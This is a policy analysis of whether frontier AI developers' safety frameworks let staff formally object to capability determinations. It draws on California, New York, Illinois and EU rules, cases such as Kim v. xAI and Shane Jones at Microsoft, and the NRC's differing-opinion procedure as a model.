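New York's existing whistleblower law may partly make up for this. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it covers significant harm to a single person, whereas California's SB 53 requires a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. An evaluator in New York might therefore find it easier than one in California to show that a disputed model poses a reportable danger.

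Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires. Before the signing, the Illinois Senate Democrats announced that the bill would give whistleblower protections to employees who raise safety concerns and require companies to publish redacted audit reports.

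An auditor checking compliance could discover that a company skipped a test, but wouldn't normally have to decide whether a "medium" score should have been "high". If a company wrote an objection rule into its framework, the auditor could also check whether the company had followed it, which would make the audit more useful to staff who object. Outsiders might then get their first regular evidence of how a developer handles dissent. But the prospect of an audit gives a cautious company another reason not to write the rule down.

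### The duties against the five questions

California's duties apply only to reports of serious danger or a violation. The last column shows what remains available to an employee whose objection involves neither.

| Question | California's SB 53 | EU code, for signatories | For an honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May staff object to the judgement? | Only by reporting a danger or violation | "Challenge of decisions" is a sign of a healthy culture | Encouraged in the EU |
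| Does the company record the objection? | Implied, since directors must see reports and responses | Key decisions only | No rule |
| Does it reach someone other than the decision-maker? | Required: officers and directors, each quarter | Active reporting channels, with no recipient specified | Encouraged in the EU, in general terms |
| Must someone answer it before release? | Monthly updates, with no link to a release | Reports "acted upon appropriately", with no deadline | No rule |
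| Does the company disclose it? | Required to the board, but not to the public | The AI Office can ask for key decisions | No rule |

New York adds nothing to the last column. Illinois's audits and whistleblower protections don't appear to add anything either.

California's quarterly reports to directors are the most valuable of these duties. If an evaluator's objection qualifies as a report of danger, the directors must eventually see it and management's response. But a company could release several models within a quarter, so the directors might learn of the objection only after the model it concerns has been released.

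### Why a compliant company can publish nothing

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, and staff concerns aren't among them. The closest is "internal governance practices" to ensure that the company carries out its procedures, which a developer could describe without mentioning staff. The anonymous channel is in a separate chapter of the law. That chapter requires the developer to tell only covered employees about their rights, through a workplace notice or a yearly written one.

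The EU code also distinguishes a company's conduct from what its framework must contain. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) treats risk culture as an addition to the contents the code requires. Signatories need to publish only a summary of their framework, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce risk. A company could therefore have a good procedure for challenging decisions, describe it to the AI Office if asked, and leave it out of what it publishes.

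The penalties give companies a reason to keep promises about staff objections out of their published frameworks. In California, a large developer that breaks its published framework can be fined up to $1 million. The Institute for Law & AI puts the state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower at no more than $10,000, although an employee who sues may also win damages. A company that promised in its framework to answer every objection before release and missed one could therefore owe up to a hundred times the maximum fine for punishing the objector. Breaking the same promise in an internal policy carries no such penalty.

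If a large developer makes a material change to a promise in its framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days. xAI may have had to publish one when it removed its anonymous channel from its framework in June, if the change was material and xAI counted as a large developer by then.

### Enforcement and guidance in 2026

California doesn't appear to have publicly enforced SB 53's employee provisions. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating the act with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the act's requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed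 to enforcing state law.

That month the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said he was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His investigation of xAI concerned sexual images that Grok had generated without people's consent, not the company's treatment of staff. He may also be able to do little about a danger that an employee reports to him, since the Institute for Law & AI argues that he has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

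On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It doesn't appear to have used those powers to address risk culture. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code of Practice consistently, but the code remains the main official guidance on what a healthy risk culture involves.

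Beginning in January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly report on disclosures by covered employees. It will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about the reports his office has reviewed, so it won't count objections raised only inside the company.

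## Recorded cases of staff objecting at these companies

No employee at the five companies appears to have publicly disputed a formal capability determination. The closest case involves Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. He says he asked for stronger tests of whether Grok, the company's chatbot, could help people make biological weapons, and that his supervisor later fired him for complaining about safety. The other cases are mostly protests and letters about military contracts, harmful images or the pace of AI development.

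### Devin Kim and xAI

Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. Nearly everything known about the dispute comes from Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), in which his lawyers argue his side. No court has tested its claims. xAI and SpaceX didn't immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Spokesman-Review, *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Neither company seems to have responded publicly since, and there seems to have been no ruling.

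Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. In December it promoted him to lead research tools under Jimmy Ba, one of its co-founders. He says he then raised these concerns:

| When | What Kim says he raised | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety, after xAI released an image generator | Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser |
| January 2025 | Grok could give usable guidance on bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba |
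| July 2025 | Grok needed stronger biological tests and training to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
| August 2025 | A written report that Grok discriminated between racial groups | The legal department, with a copy to Ba |
| 12 September 2025 | Progress on the safety project | Elon Musk |

Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September. On the Monday evening, Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim says he phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks told Ba there was no basis for the dismissal. That night Kim messaged Musk to ask for his job back and got no reply.

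The July complaint is close to the test case, because Kim argued that the company hadn't tested hard enough for a biological danger. But his lawyers don't describe a formal finding he disputed or a threshold he thought Grok had crossed. xAI promised anonymous reporting in its framework less than four weeks before the dismissal, and by then Kim had been raising his concerns openly for months.

Kim's lawyers had to present a technical argument as a claim about lawbreaking, because the state whistleblower law he relies on protects reports of illegal conduct. California's newer protections for AI safety staff were not yet in force. The lawyers argue that dangerous answers from Grok could violate federal restrictions on distributing weapons information, and that its biases conflicted with state policy on AI. The bias claim may be easier to prove, since Kim sent that report to the legal department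 in writing. His earlier warnings about weapons seem to have been mostly spoken, and Ba may remember them differently.

There are some reasons to be cautious about Kim's account. His lawyers also claim that Ba fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting, a motive unrelated to safety. In October 2025 Kim announced his departure in a cheerful post about the tools he had built. TechCrunch's *xAI sued for firing an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* quotes the opening lines, which don't mention a dismissal. This is weak evidence against his account, since people who have just lost a job often write politely about it. Hendrycks, the most important witness, also co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that named Kim its president shortly before he sued. Ba left xAI in February 2026, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, so the company would be defending a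 decision by someone who no longer works there.

If Kim's account is right, escalating his concerns wasn't enough to protect him. They reached the head of the legal department and the chief executive, and he says Musk favoured proper safety tests and doubted that Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models. But Ba could still fire Kim, and did so three days after Kim's meeting with Musk. Nobody seems to have had a duty to respond to Kim's proposals during the nine months he was making them.

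A lawsuit is a slow way to get an answer to an objection. Kim filed his almost nine months after his dismissal, and a dispute at SpaceX suggests the case could take much longer. In June 2022 eight SpaceX engineers helped write or circulate a letter criticising Musk's sexual posts on Twitter. The company fired four of them the next day and the others within weeks. International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks* reports that in November 2026 an appeals court was still deciding whether their case belonged in open court or private arbitration. They won that point because a federal law lets workers with sexual harassment claims avoid arbitration. That law wouldn't cover a complaint about biological tests, so if Kim signed an arbitration agreement, xAI could try to move his case to a private hearing.

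Reports about the rest of xAI's safety staff are consistent with Kim's account but don't confirm it. His lawyers say most of the safety team left after he did. In February 2026 The Verge quoted an unnamed former employee who called safety "a dead org" at the company. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November over sexual images that Grok had generated, and alleged that the team testing Grok's safeguards had shrunk to two or three people, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*. SpaceX said it continually tests its protections and had strengthened them, but its statement didn't address the team's size. If the team is that small, an evaluator who disagreed with a colleague might have nobody else in the company qualified to judge the dispute.

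### Microsoft's image generator and its cloud contracts

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's AI image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time in late 2023 and found that it produced violent and sexualised pictures. In an account CNBC published in March 2024, Jones said he had reported the problem internally and Microsoft had referred him to OpenAI, whose model powered the product. When OpenAI didn't reply, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. He then wrote to US senators, and in March to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. He asked the board for an independent review of how the company handled reports of AI incidents.

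Microsoft responded that it had robust internal channels for such concerns and encouraged staff to use them. Within days of the story, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts Jones had complained about. His internal reports had not produced the change he wanted in about three months, but press coverage seems to have produced part of it in less than a week. Microsoft may already have been working on the filters, but given the timing, that is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

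Jones could make his case in public because anyone with an account could enter the same prompts and see the pictures. A biological evaluator who disputes the rating of an unreleased model can't do this because the evidence is confidential, and publishing the model's most dangerous answers could cause harm.

During protests at Microsoft in 2025, a group called No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of enabling human-rights abuses by selling cloud and AI services to Israel's military. Microsoft fired several employees after protests on its premises, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. In September it confirmed parts of a Guardian investigation that found Israeli military intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. GeekWire reported that Microsoft then cut off some services to the unit responsible. In November the company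 added the Trusted Technology Review section to its reporting portal.

Smith told staff that Microsoft had acted after investigating a news story. He didn't credit the protesters, although their months of pressure probably made the story harder to ignore. The protesters' main gain was that Microsoft partly changed whom it serves.

### Letters at Google and Amazon

Google staff have signed letters about AI since at least 2018, mostly about who may use the technology. Amazon employees wrote to their company about AI in November 2025.

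| Letter | Signers | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018, against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage | More than 3,000 | Google said about two months later that it wouldn't renew the contract |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024, against military contracts | Nearly 200 | Managers restated existing policy |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind, June 2024, for a right to warn about AI risks | 13, two of them from DeepMind | Google's later safety frameworks include no such right |
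| Amazon, November 2025, against the speed and some uses of its AI work | More than 1,000, anonymously | Amazon hasn't published a new safety framework |
| Google and OpenAI, early 2026, for limits on military AI | Hundreds | Google reached an agreement with the Pentagon in April, and some employees resigned |

The 2018 letter, which The New York Times reported, is the clearest success. Its signers opposed a single contract with an end date, so Google could meet their demand by letting it lapse. A dispute over a capability determination is harder to settle, because the company has to decide whether the employee is right.

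TIME reported in August that about 5% of DeepMind's staff had signed a 2024 internal letter calling for a new governance body to keep the military from using DeepMind's technology. At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, who co-chairs the council that reviews DeepMind's projects, had said that the division wouldn't design AI for weapons or mass surveillance. People who spoke to TIME said they still had no meaningful response three months after the letter. No rule required DeepMind to decide on the signers' proposal.

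Staff who wrote the "right to warn" letter came closest to asking for a staff objection provision. Robins-Early's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two from DeepMind. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported their complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal conduct, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked for an anonymous process to take "risk-related concerns" to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. An evaluator with an honest doubt about a model could have used this process. It named who would receive an objection, but the signers didn't ask for an answer before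 release.

At Amazon the organisers were employees who had earlier campaigned on climate change. Wired reported that they accused the company of a "warp-speed" approach to AI. They wanted limits on surveillance and on data centres' energy use, and working groups that would give employees below management a say in how Amazon uses AI. These groups would influence general policy but wouldn't let an individual tester contest a threshold. The signers were anonymous, which protected them but also means outsiders can't tell whether any of them worked on Amazon's frontier models.

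TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes the 2026 letter on military AI. The signers believed that the US government was playing the companies against each other, and they wanted staff at each company to know where staff at the other stood, which an internal channel couldn't have achieved. Google's later agreement with the Pentagon suggests that solidarity across companies didn't change its decision, though it may have influenced the terms.

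### Meta

There appears to be no public record of a Meta employee objecting to a frontier model's risk rating or to its release under the framework. The best-documented dispute about an AI product at Meta concerns chatbots that play romantic characters. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal documents that New Mexico had filed in a child-safety lawsuit against the company. According to the state, safety staff had warned that the chatbots could have sexual conversations, and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved minors' access to them anyway. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a false picture.

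Those staff members objected through the ordinary route of writing to colleagues and managers, and the public learned about it only because a state sued and obtained the emails. They argued that a consumer product was inappropriate for children, not that Meta had misjudged a model's abilities. The case shows that a written objection can become public years later, when the person who wrote it may no longer control how others present it.

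### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) described the aim as being able to slow development if necessary. The signers did not ask any company to withhold a particular model.

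The number of signers depends on the date. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 names, including 267 people who signed anonymously. The developer Simon Willison gave a count of 1,324 a few days later. The first day's list breaks down by employer:

| Employer | Signers on 28 July |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
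| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| All others combined | 18 |

Google and Meta staff made up 253 of the signers, or 22%. At least eight of the 18 others worked at two smaller companies, Thinking Machines and Inherent, so at most ten worked at Microsoft, Amazon and xAI combined. One named signer worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon.

These numbers do not reliably measure how worried staff are at each company. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, so their employees took little risk by signing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at Microsoft, Amazon and xAI may have disagreed with the statement, feared their managers or never received the link.

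Staff used a public letter because no employer could grant the request alone. Axios reported that the signers acknowledged that a single laboratory could not realistically slow down while its rivals continued. If a Google engineer had sent the same request through an internal channel, even a sympathetic executive could have replied that Google would lose ground by slowing down alone. A letter to the government, signed by people at competing companies, was a sensible way to ask for a solution that requires all of the companies to act.

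The signers included people who help decide whether models are safe. One was Summer Yue, Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, who is one of the two officials who assign Meta's risk thresholds. Another was Anca Dragan, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment, who helped announce the current version of its framework. Some of the other signers from Meta worked on its preparedness research and its tests for frontier risks. A manager who publicly supports an international pause mechanism may listen to a junior evaluator's doubts about a release but, like any other decision-maker, could still reject the objection if she believes her team rated the model correctly.

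Two of the companies quickly supported the statement, but it contained no staff objection for any company to answer. Later cooperation between the companies on pacing led to a lawsuit. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) describes a proposed class action by AI users who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's successor of breaking antitrust law by slowing development together. The suit is not about the employees' letter.

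### What the public cases can show

Most of these cases became public because an internal route had failed or because staff had chosen not to use one. Jones went to the press after his reports got nowhere, and Kim sued after he lost his job. When a company accepts an objection, nobody has a reason to write a letter or hire a lawyer. An evaluator at Google or Microsoft, for example, could have persuaded a manager to repeat a biology test without leaving any public record.

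For this reason, we can't infer from the number of public cases how often companies handle objections badly. For example, a hundred employees at each of two companies might object in a year. Managers at the first company resolve 98 of the objections fairly, and the remaining two employees go to the press. Managers at the second ignore all hundred, but 98 of the employees are too afraid to go public. Both companies have two public cases. A company with no public cases might have excellent managers, frightened staff or very few people who know enough to object.

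Military contracts and offensive images are easy for outsiders to understand, and an employee can discuss them without revealing much about an unreleased model. A dispute over whether testers spent enough effort on a virology evaluation is confidential and hard to explain. We should therefore expect few public disputes over capability determinations, even if such disputes are common inside the companies.

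The cases are better evidence of particular weaknesses. Microsoft encouraged Jones to use internal channels that he had already tried. The DeepMind staff could put a proposal to their managers but couldn't require anyone to decide on it. Kim's account, if a court accepts it, would show that an employee can take safety concerns to the chief executive and still be fired by the supervisor he complained about.

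Kim's complaint may also describe a successful internal challenge. His lawyers allege that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of the model Grok Code 1 to avoid tests that EU rules required, and that Musk "ultimately had to intervene". They don't explain who alerted Musk, what he changed, or whether xAI then ran the tests. If the allegation is true, someone inside xAI raised a release decision with a more senior person in time to affect it. The allegation became public ten months later, in a lawsuit about a different matter.

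## What the absence of a provision shows

None of the five companies has published a staff objection provision. Microsoft comes closest, with partial answers to three of the five questions. The table gives the scores for the text that appears to be in force at each company in October 2026.

| Question | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Meta, version 2, April 2026 | xAI, June 2026 | Microsoft, February 2026 | Amazon, February 2025 |
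|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May staff object to the judgement? | Silent | Silent | Silent | Partly | Silent |
| Does the company record the objection? | Silent | Silent | Silent | Partly | Silent |
| Does it reach someone other than the decision-maker? | Silent | Silent | Silent | Partly | Silent |
| Must someone answer it before release? | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Does the company disclose it? | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

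In total, 22 of the 25 answers are that the framework has no relevant provision. No company has promised in its framework to answer an objection before release, or to tell its board, a regulator or the public that someone objected.

How much a missing provision shows about a company depends on why it is missing. There are at least five plausible reasons, and more than one may apply at the same company.

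### Why a framework might be silent

A company whose framework has no provision for staff objections may still have a procedure that it hasn't published. There is direct evidence that Google's framework omits channels that the company has. The framework doesn't mention staff reports or retaliation, but in the Future of Life Institute's survey for its November 2025 whistleblowing indicator, Google DeepMind answered that the company's policies covered violations of the framework.

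Managers may also think that general ethics channels are enough. In the same survey, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their whistleblowing policies covered "credible safety concerns that may not violate specific policies". Meta said the same in the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). An evaluator who believes that a model has crossed a biological threshold surely has a credible safety concern, so a manager at Google or Meta could honestly say that the company already covers the case. Microsoft sends concerns about its framework to its existing channels, which suggests similar thinking.

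This is the best-supported of the five explanations, but the answers came from a multiple-choice form, and neither Google nor Meta has published the full policy behind them. A channel designed for misconduct may also be too slow for objections to a model release. Google said in 2025 that it acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches a final outcome within 90, and that the employee can go to regulators if Google misses a deadline. Those limits are reasonable for a fraud inquiry, but a company could release a model and sell it for two months before the 90 days ran out.

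xAI's answers in 2025 were much narrower. It said its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations, although its framework at the time also promised a channel for reporting breaches of the framework. Either the person who filled in the form forgot about that promise or the policy didn't yet reflect it. Survey answers can therefore understate what a company offers as well as overstate it.

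A less flattering possible reason is that lawyers prefer not to create records of disagreement. If someone used a model in an attack, the victims' lawyers would ask for any file showing that someone testing it for biological risks had warned the company. A state government has already used internal staff warnings against Meta in court. No company has given this reason, though a company would be unlikely to say so. Microsoft provides some evidence against it, because the company asks for a written statement of concerns about the validity of each evaluation. Discouraging formal objections also doesn't prevent records, since a worried evaluator will probably write emails and chat messages, which tend to be less careful than a formal objection and don't include the company's reply.

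Some companies may have deliberately left the judgement to one executive. Meta fits this explanation best, because it names the Chief AI Officer as the person who approves a release. A reasonable argument for this design is that one named person is easier to hold responsible than a committee. But an executive could keep full authority over releases and still be required to read and answer objections, so the wish for a single decision-maker doesn't explain the missing objection rule. Google and xAI don't name a decision-maker, so there isn't enough public information to tell whether anyone there chose such a design.

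Finally, the drafters may not have thought of including a staff objection provision. METR lists nine elements that safety frameworks tend to share, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and plans for updating the policy. It found accountability measures in all twelve frameworks it surveyed, but a procedure for staff disagreement isn't among the nine elements. California's list of subjects that a framework must cover doesn't include one either. A drafter who worked from these lists, or from other companies' frameworks, could easily have missed it.

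Amazon's omission is the most likely to be a simple oversight. The company published its framework in February 2025, five months before the EU code of practice described "challenge of decisions" as a sign of a healthy risk culture. Oversight is a less likely explanation for Google, which signed the code and then wrote a governance paragraph that closely follows the code's measure on assigning responsibility. The measure on risk culture comes two measures later, so somebody at Google had probably read both.

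### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished procedure | Figures on how many objections staff filed and who answered them | Evaluators who have never heard of a procedure |
| General channels thought enough | A technical dispute that the whistleblowing team settled on its merits | Disputes that investigators closed because nobody had broken a rule |
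| Lawyers' caution about records | Advice to staff to raise doubts only in person | Evaluation files that include minority views |
| One executive by design | Drafts in which the company considered a dissent rule and rejected it for this reason | An executive who already asks for written dissent and replies to it |
| Nobody thought of it | A provision in the next version, after someone points out the gap | An earlier staff proposal for such a rule |

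Most of this evidence is private, and lawyers' advice will usually stay confidential. The easiest evidence to obtain is the number of objections. A journalist or researcher could ask each company how many times staff formally disagreed with a capability determination in the past year, and how many of those objections were answered before release. A company with a working procedure could reply without revealing anything about a model or an employee. If a company said it had no way of counting objections, that would show it doesn't keep adequate records of them. A refusal to answer would be weaker evidence, because companies refuse most questions.

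Later revisions can help show whether a company left out a staff objection provision by mistake. A mistake is easy to fix once someone points it out, and a company that revises its framework every few months will soon have a chance to do so. If staff or outsiders ask for a provision and several later versions still lack one, a mistake becomes a poor explanation.

### How much silence should change an estimate

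Suppose a reader thinks a company is as likely as not to have an internal procedure for staff objections, then finds that its safety framework doesn't mention one. How far the reader should lower that estimate depends on how often companies that have such a procedure mention it in their frameworks.

The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Imagine 200 companies, of which 100 have a procedure and 100 don't. Of the 100 that have one, 60 mention it in their frameworks and 40 don't. Of the 100 without one, 5 appear to mention one anyway, because a phrase such as "escalation procedures" misleads the reader, and 95 are silent. There are then 135 silent frameworks, and 40 of them belong to companies with a procedure. As a formula:

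P(procedure | silence) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

The silence has lowered the reader's estimate from 50% to about 30%.

Now suppose that companies usually treat such procedures as internal business, so only 20 of the 100 that have one mention it. The other 80 are silent, as are the same 95 companies that have no procedure. The chance that a silent company has a procedure is 80 in 175, or about 46%. The reader has learned almost nothing from the silence, and would be unwise to accuse the company of ignoring its staff.

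The absence of a provision is stronger evidence that a company has no procedure when companies with procedures usually publish them. If 95 of the 100 companies with a procedure mentioned it, finding no mention in a framework would lower the estimated probability that the company has one to 5%.

Six developers have publicly described some internal policy for reporting concerns: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in 2025, xAI. Four of the six mention such a channel in their current frameworks, while Google and xAI don't. As a rough estimate, then, two-thirds of developers with an ordinary reporting channel mention it in their frameworks. That is close to the 60% in the first example, although six companies are far too few to rely on.

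Companies are probably less likely to mention a procedure for technical disagreements than a whistleblowing hotline. Legislators and journalists ask about whistleblowing, so a company benefits from advertising a hotline, but hardly anyone asks how a testing team settles an argument about a virology score. The absence of objection procedures from these five frameworks therefore seems to be only weak evidence that the companies have no private ones.

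The five omissions are also not five independent pieces of evidence, because the companies read each other's frameworks and work from the same laws and guidance. If each company left out objection provisions because the others did, five omissions are little more evidence than one.

Two competitors have published provisions for staff reports or feedback without obvious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy lets staff report noncompliance to an executive who doesn't work under the officer in charge, and promises to share internal feedback on each risk report with the company's board and with an independent trust that helps choose the board. OpenAI lets employees see summaries of test results and has published in full the policy under which it promises to investigate their reports.

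Anthropic's promise about feedback is the more useful of the two for an evaluator with an honest disagreement, because the objection could reach people above the decision-makers. But the board and the trust receive the feedback after the chief executive and the responsible officer have approved the report, so they may learn of an objection too late to act on it. Neither promise is a full staff objection provision, but if more companies copied them, the absence of such promises at the remaining companies would be more informative.

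### What outside ratings measure

The *AI Safety Index* is the fullest outside rating that bears on staff concerns. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. It relied mostly on public documents and also sent each company a survey. Seven independent experts then reviewed the evidence and graded the companies from A to F in the areas the experts knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

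Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey. xAI, which had answered in 2025, didn't. The institute doesn't rate Microsoft or Amazon, so its index omits the company with the best score on the five questions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade for governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
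| Grade for safety framework | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Quality of whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Of which: provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Of which: how the company investigates reports | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Full whistleblowing policy published | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

xAI's low grades may even be generous today. The institute judged it on its framework of August 2025, which still included the promise of anonymous reporting that xAI dropped in June 2026.

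The institute's staff based the whistleblowing scores on 29 items, taken mainly from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and rated each company from 0 to 10 on each item. The items cover matters that the five questions leave out, such as whether a report can be anonymous, whether the policy lists the kinds of retaliation it forbids, whether it protects contractors and former employees, and whether a confidentiality agreement can stop someone from speaking about safety. An employee would want to know about most of these matters before objecting. A company with an excellent rule for recording and answering objections could still do badly on these points, and few people would then dare to use the rule.

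Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored 10 for protecting staff who report violations of safety frameworks, but none of the 29 items covers whether a company must answer a technical disagreement before release. The closest item covers a formal right to appeal the outcome of an investigation to an independent body or a board committee. Google scored 5 on it, and every other company scored 0.

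Ratings of private policies depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The institute gives 0 points where it has no information, so a company with a good policy that it won't describe gets the same score as a company with no policy. Google said in 2025 that it acknowledges reports within seven days and reported no changes in 2026, yet the institute gave it 0 for this on its 2026 scoresheet. The panel's governance grades also cover matters that have little to do with staff, such as whether a company's legal structure allows it to put safety before profit.

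The index also covers how companies treat people who speak up, which can't be learned from reading a framework. The institute's idea of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. The reviewers thought Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had fallen short of their written policies. They were harshest about Meta, which has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who wrote a critical memoir.

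The index's section on safety frameworks borrows its structure from SaferAI, whose 2025 audit covered all twelve published frameworks, including Microsoft's and Amazon's. The index applies the audit's idea of "challenge functions" under the heading "Advisory and Challenge", where it credits Anthropic's responsible officer and OpenAI's group of safety advisers. Their job is to question decisions, whereas an objection provision is for a tester with a different job.

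Neither Google's nor xAI's framework addresses any of the five questions, but Google's whistleblowing policy scores more than five times as high as xAI's in the index. The index is more useful to an evaluator choosing between job offers from the two companies, because it gives a better idea of what would happen after a complaint. Someone drafting an objection rule would learn more from the five questions, since a company can score high on whistleblowing without requiring anyone to respond to a disagreement.

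### Whether the absence matters

Staff can probably resolve most disagreements without an objection provision, because testing teams are small and their members talk to each other. An evaluator who thinks a colleague has misread a result can say so at the next meeting, and a good manager will repeat the test. A form would only slow this down. Informal discussion works less well when the manager is the person who is wrong, or when the release is two days away and everyone else has already agreed. A provision would be for those cases and needn't replace ordinary conversations.

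Companies can also argue that outside testers are a better check than internal dissent because they have less to fear. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned outside tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in four areas, including weapons and loss of control. It also said that it publishes its own summary of the testers' findings and has the final say over what the summary includes. Much like a dissenting employee, an outside tester who disagreed with Google's conclusion could therefore tell the company but would have no promise that Google would tell anyone else.

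A more sceptical argument is that a promise in a framework is worth little because the company can delete it, as xAI did with anonymous reporting. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development if their models came too close to a danger threshold. On this view, there is little reason to expect a promise to answer junior staff to last longer than those pledges.

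A published promise might not last, but outsiders could see that xAI had removed one only because xAI had published it. A company can drop an internal rule without anyone outside noticing. The retreat from pause commitments also makes objections more important, because an employee who can no longer point to a fixed rule needs someone who is required to hear the objection.

The strongest reason to think the absence matters is that few other people check these decisions. The index's reviewers found that almost no company obtains genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. When a company has officially placed a model below a threshold, an evaluator who disagrees may be one of only a few people who have seen the evidence and think the finding is wrong. If that person's objection goes no further than the team, nobody else is likely to catch the mistake before release.

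There is no public case at the five companies in which a staff member warned that a model was more dangerous than the company had decided and was later proved correct. The testing teams may get these judgements right, or settle them fairly, in which case a formal rule would solve a problem that doesn't exist. Confidentiality keeps the public from seeing either a good record or a bad one.

Supporters of a provision don't need to prove that companies are ignoring warnings. A basic rule would take perhaps a few hours of a senior person's time for each objection, while mistakenly releasing a model that helps people build biological weapons could be catastrophic. Companies need the rule if disagreements are common, and it will take almost no time if they are rare. This argument would fail only if staff filed many weak objections to delay releases, and a company that kept a record of objections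 would soon know whether they did.

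## How to write an objection provision

A company writing an objection provision could adapt the procedures of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, or NASA. Both let staff formally dispute a technical judgement without accusing anyone of misconduct. Neither procedure would suit an AI company unchanged, because the NRC's takes months and NASA's lets a manager proceed while the dispute continues.

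### The nuclear regulator's procedure

Under an NRC directive (NRC, 2023), employees and contractors may file a formal objection, called a differing professional opinion, against an established technical, legal or policy position connected with the agency's mission. The agency expects them to talk to their managers first unless they have good reason not to.

On a standard form, the filer summarises the official position, explains the disagreement and describes what could happen if the agency doesn't change its mind. The filer may also suggest people to review the case. The procedure then has five steps:

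1. A program manager screens the form within 10 business days.
2. The manager may spend another 10 trying to settle the matter, usually by bringing the filer and the decision-maker together.
3. If that fails, the agency has 10 business days to appoint a panel, normally of three people, including one from the filer's list. The chair normally comes from another office, and the panel should leave out anyone who helped form the disputed position.
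4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the filer, investigates, and reports within 75 business days.
5. The director of the office that produced the disputed document normally decides within 30 business days and gives written reasons.

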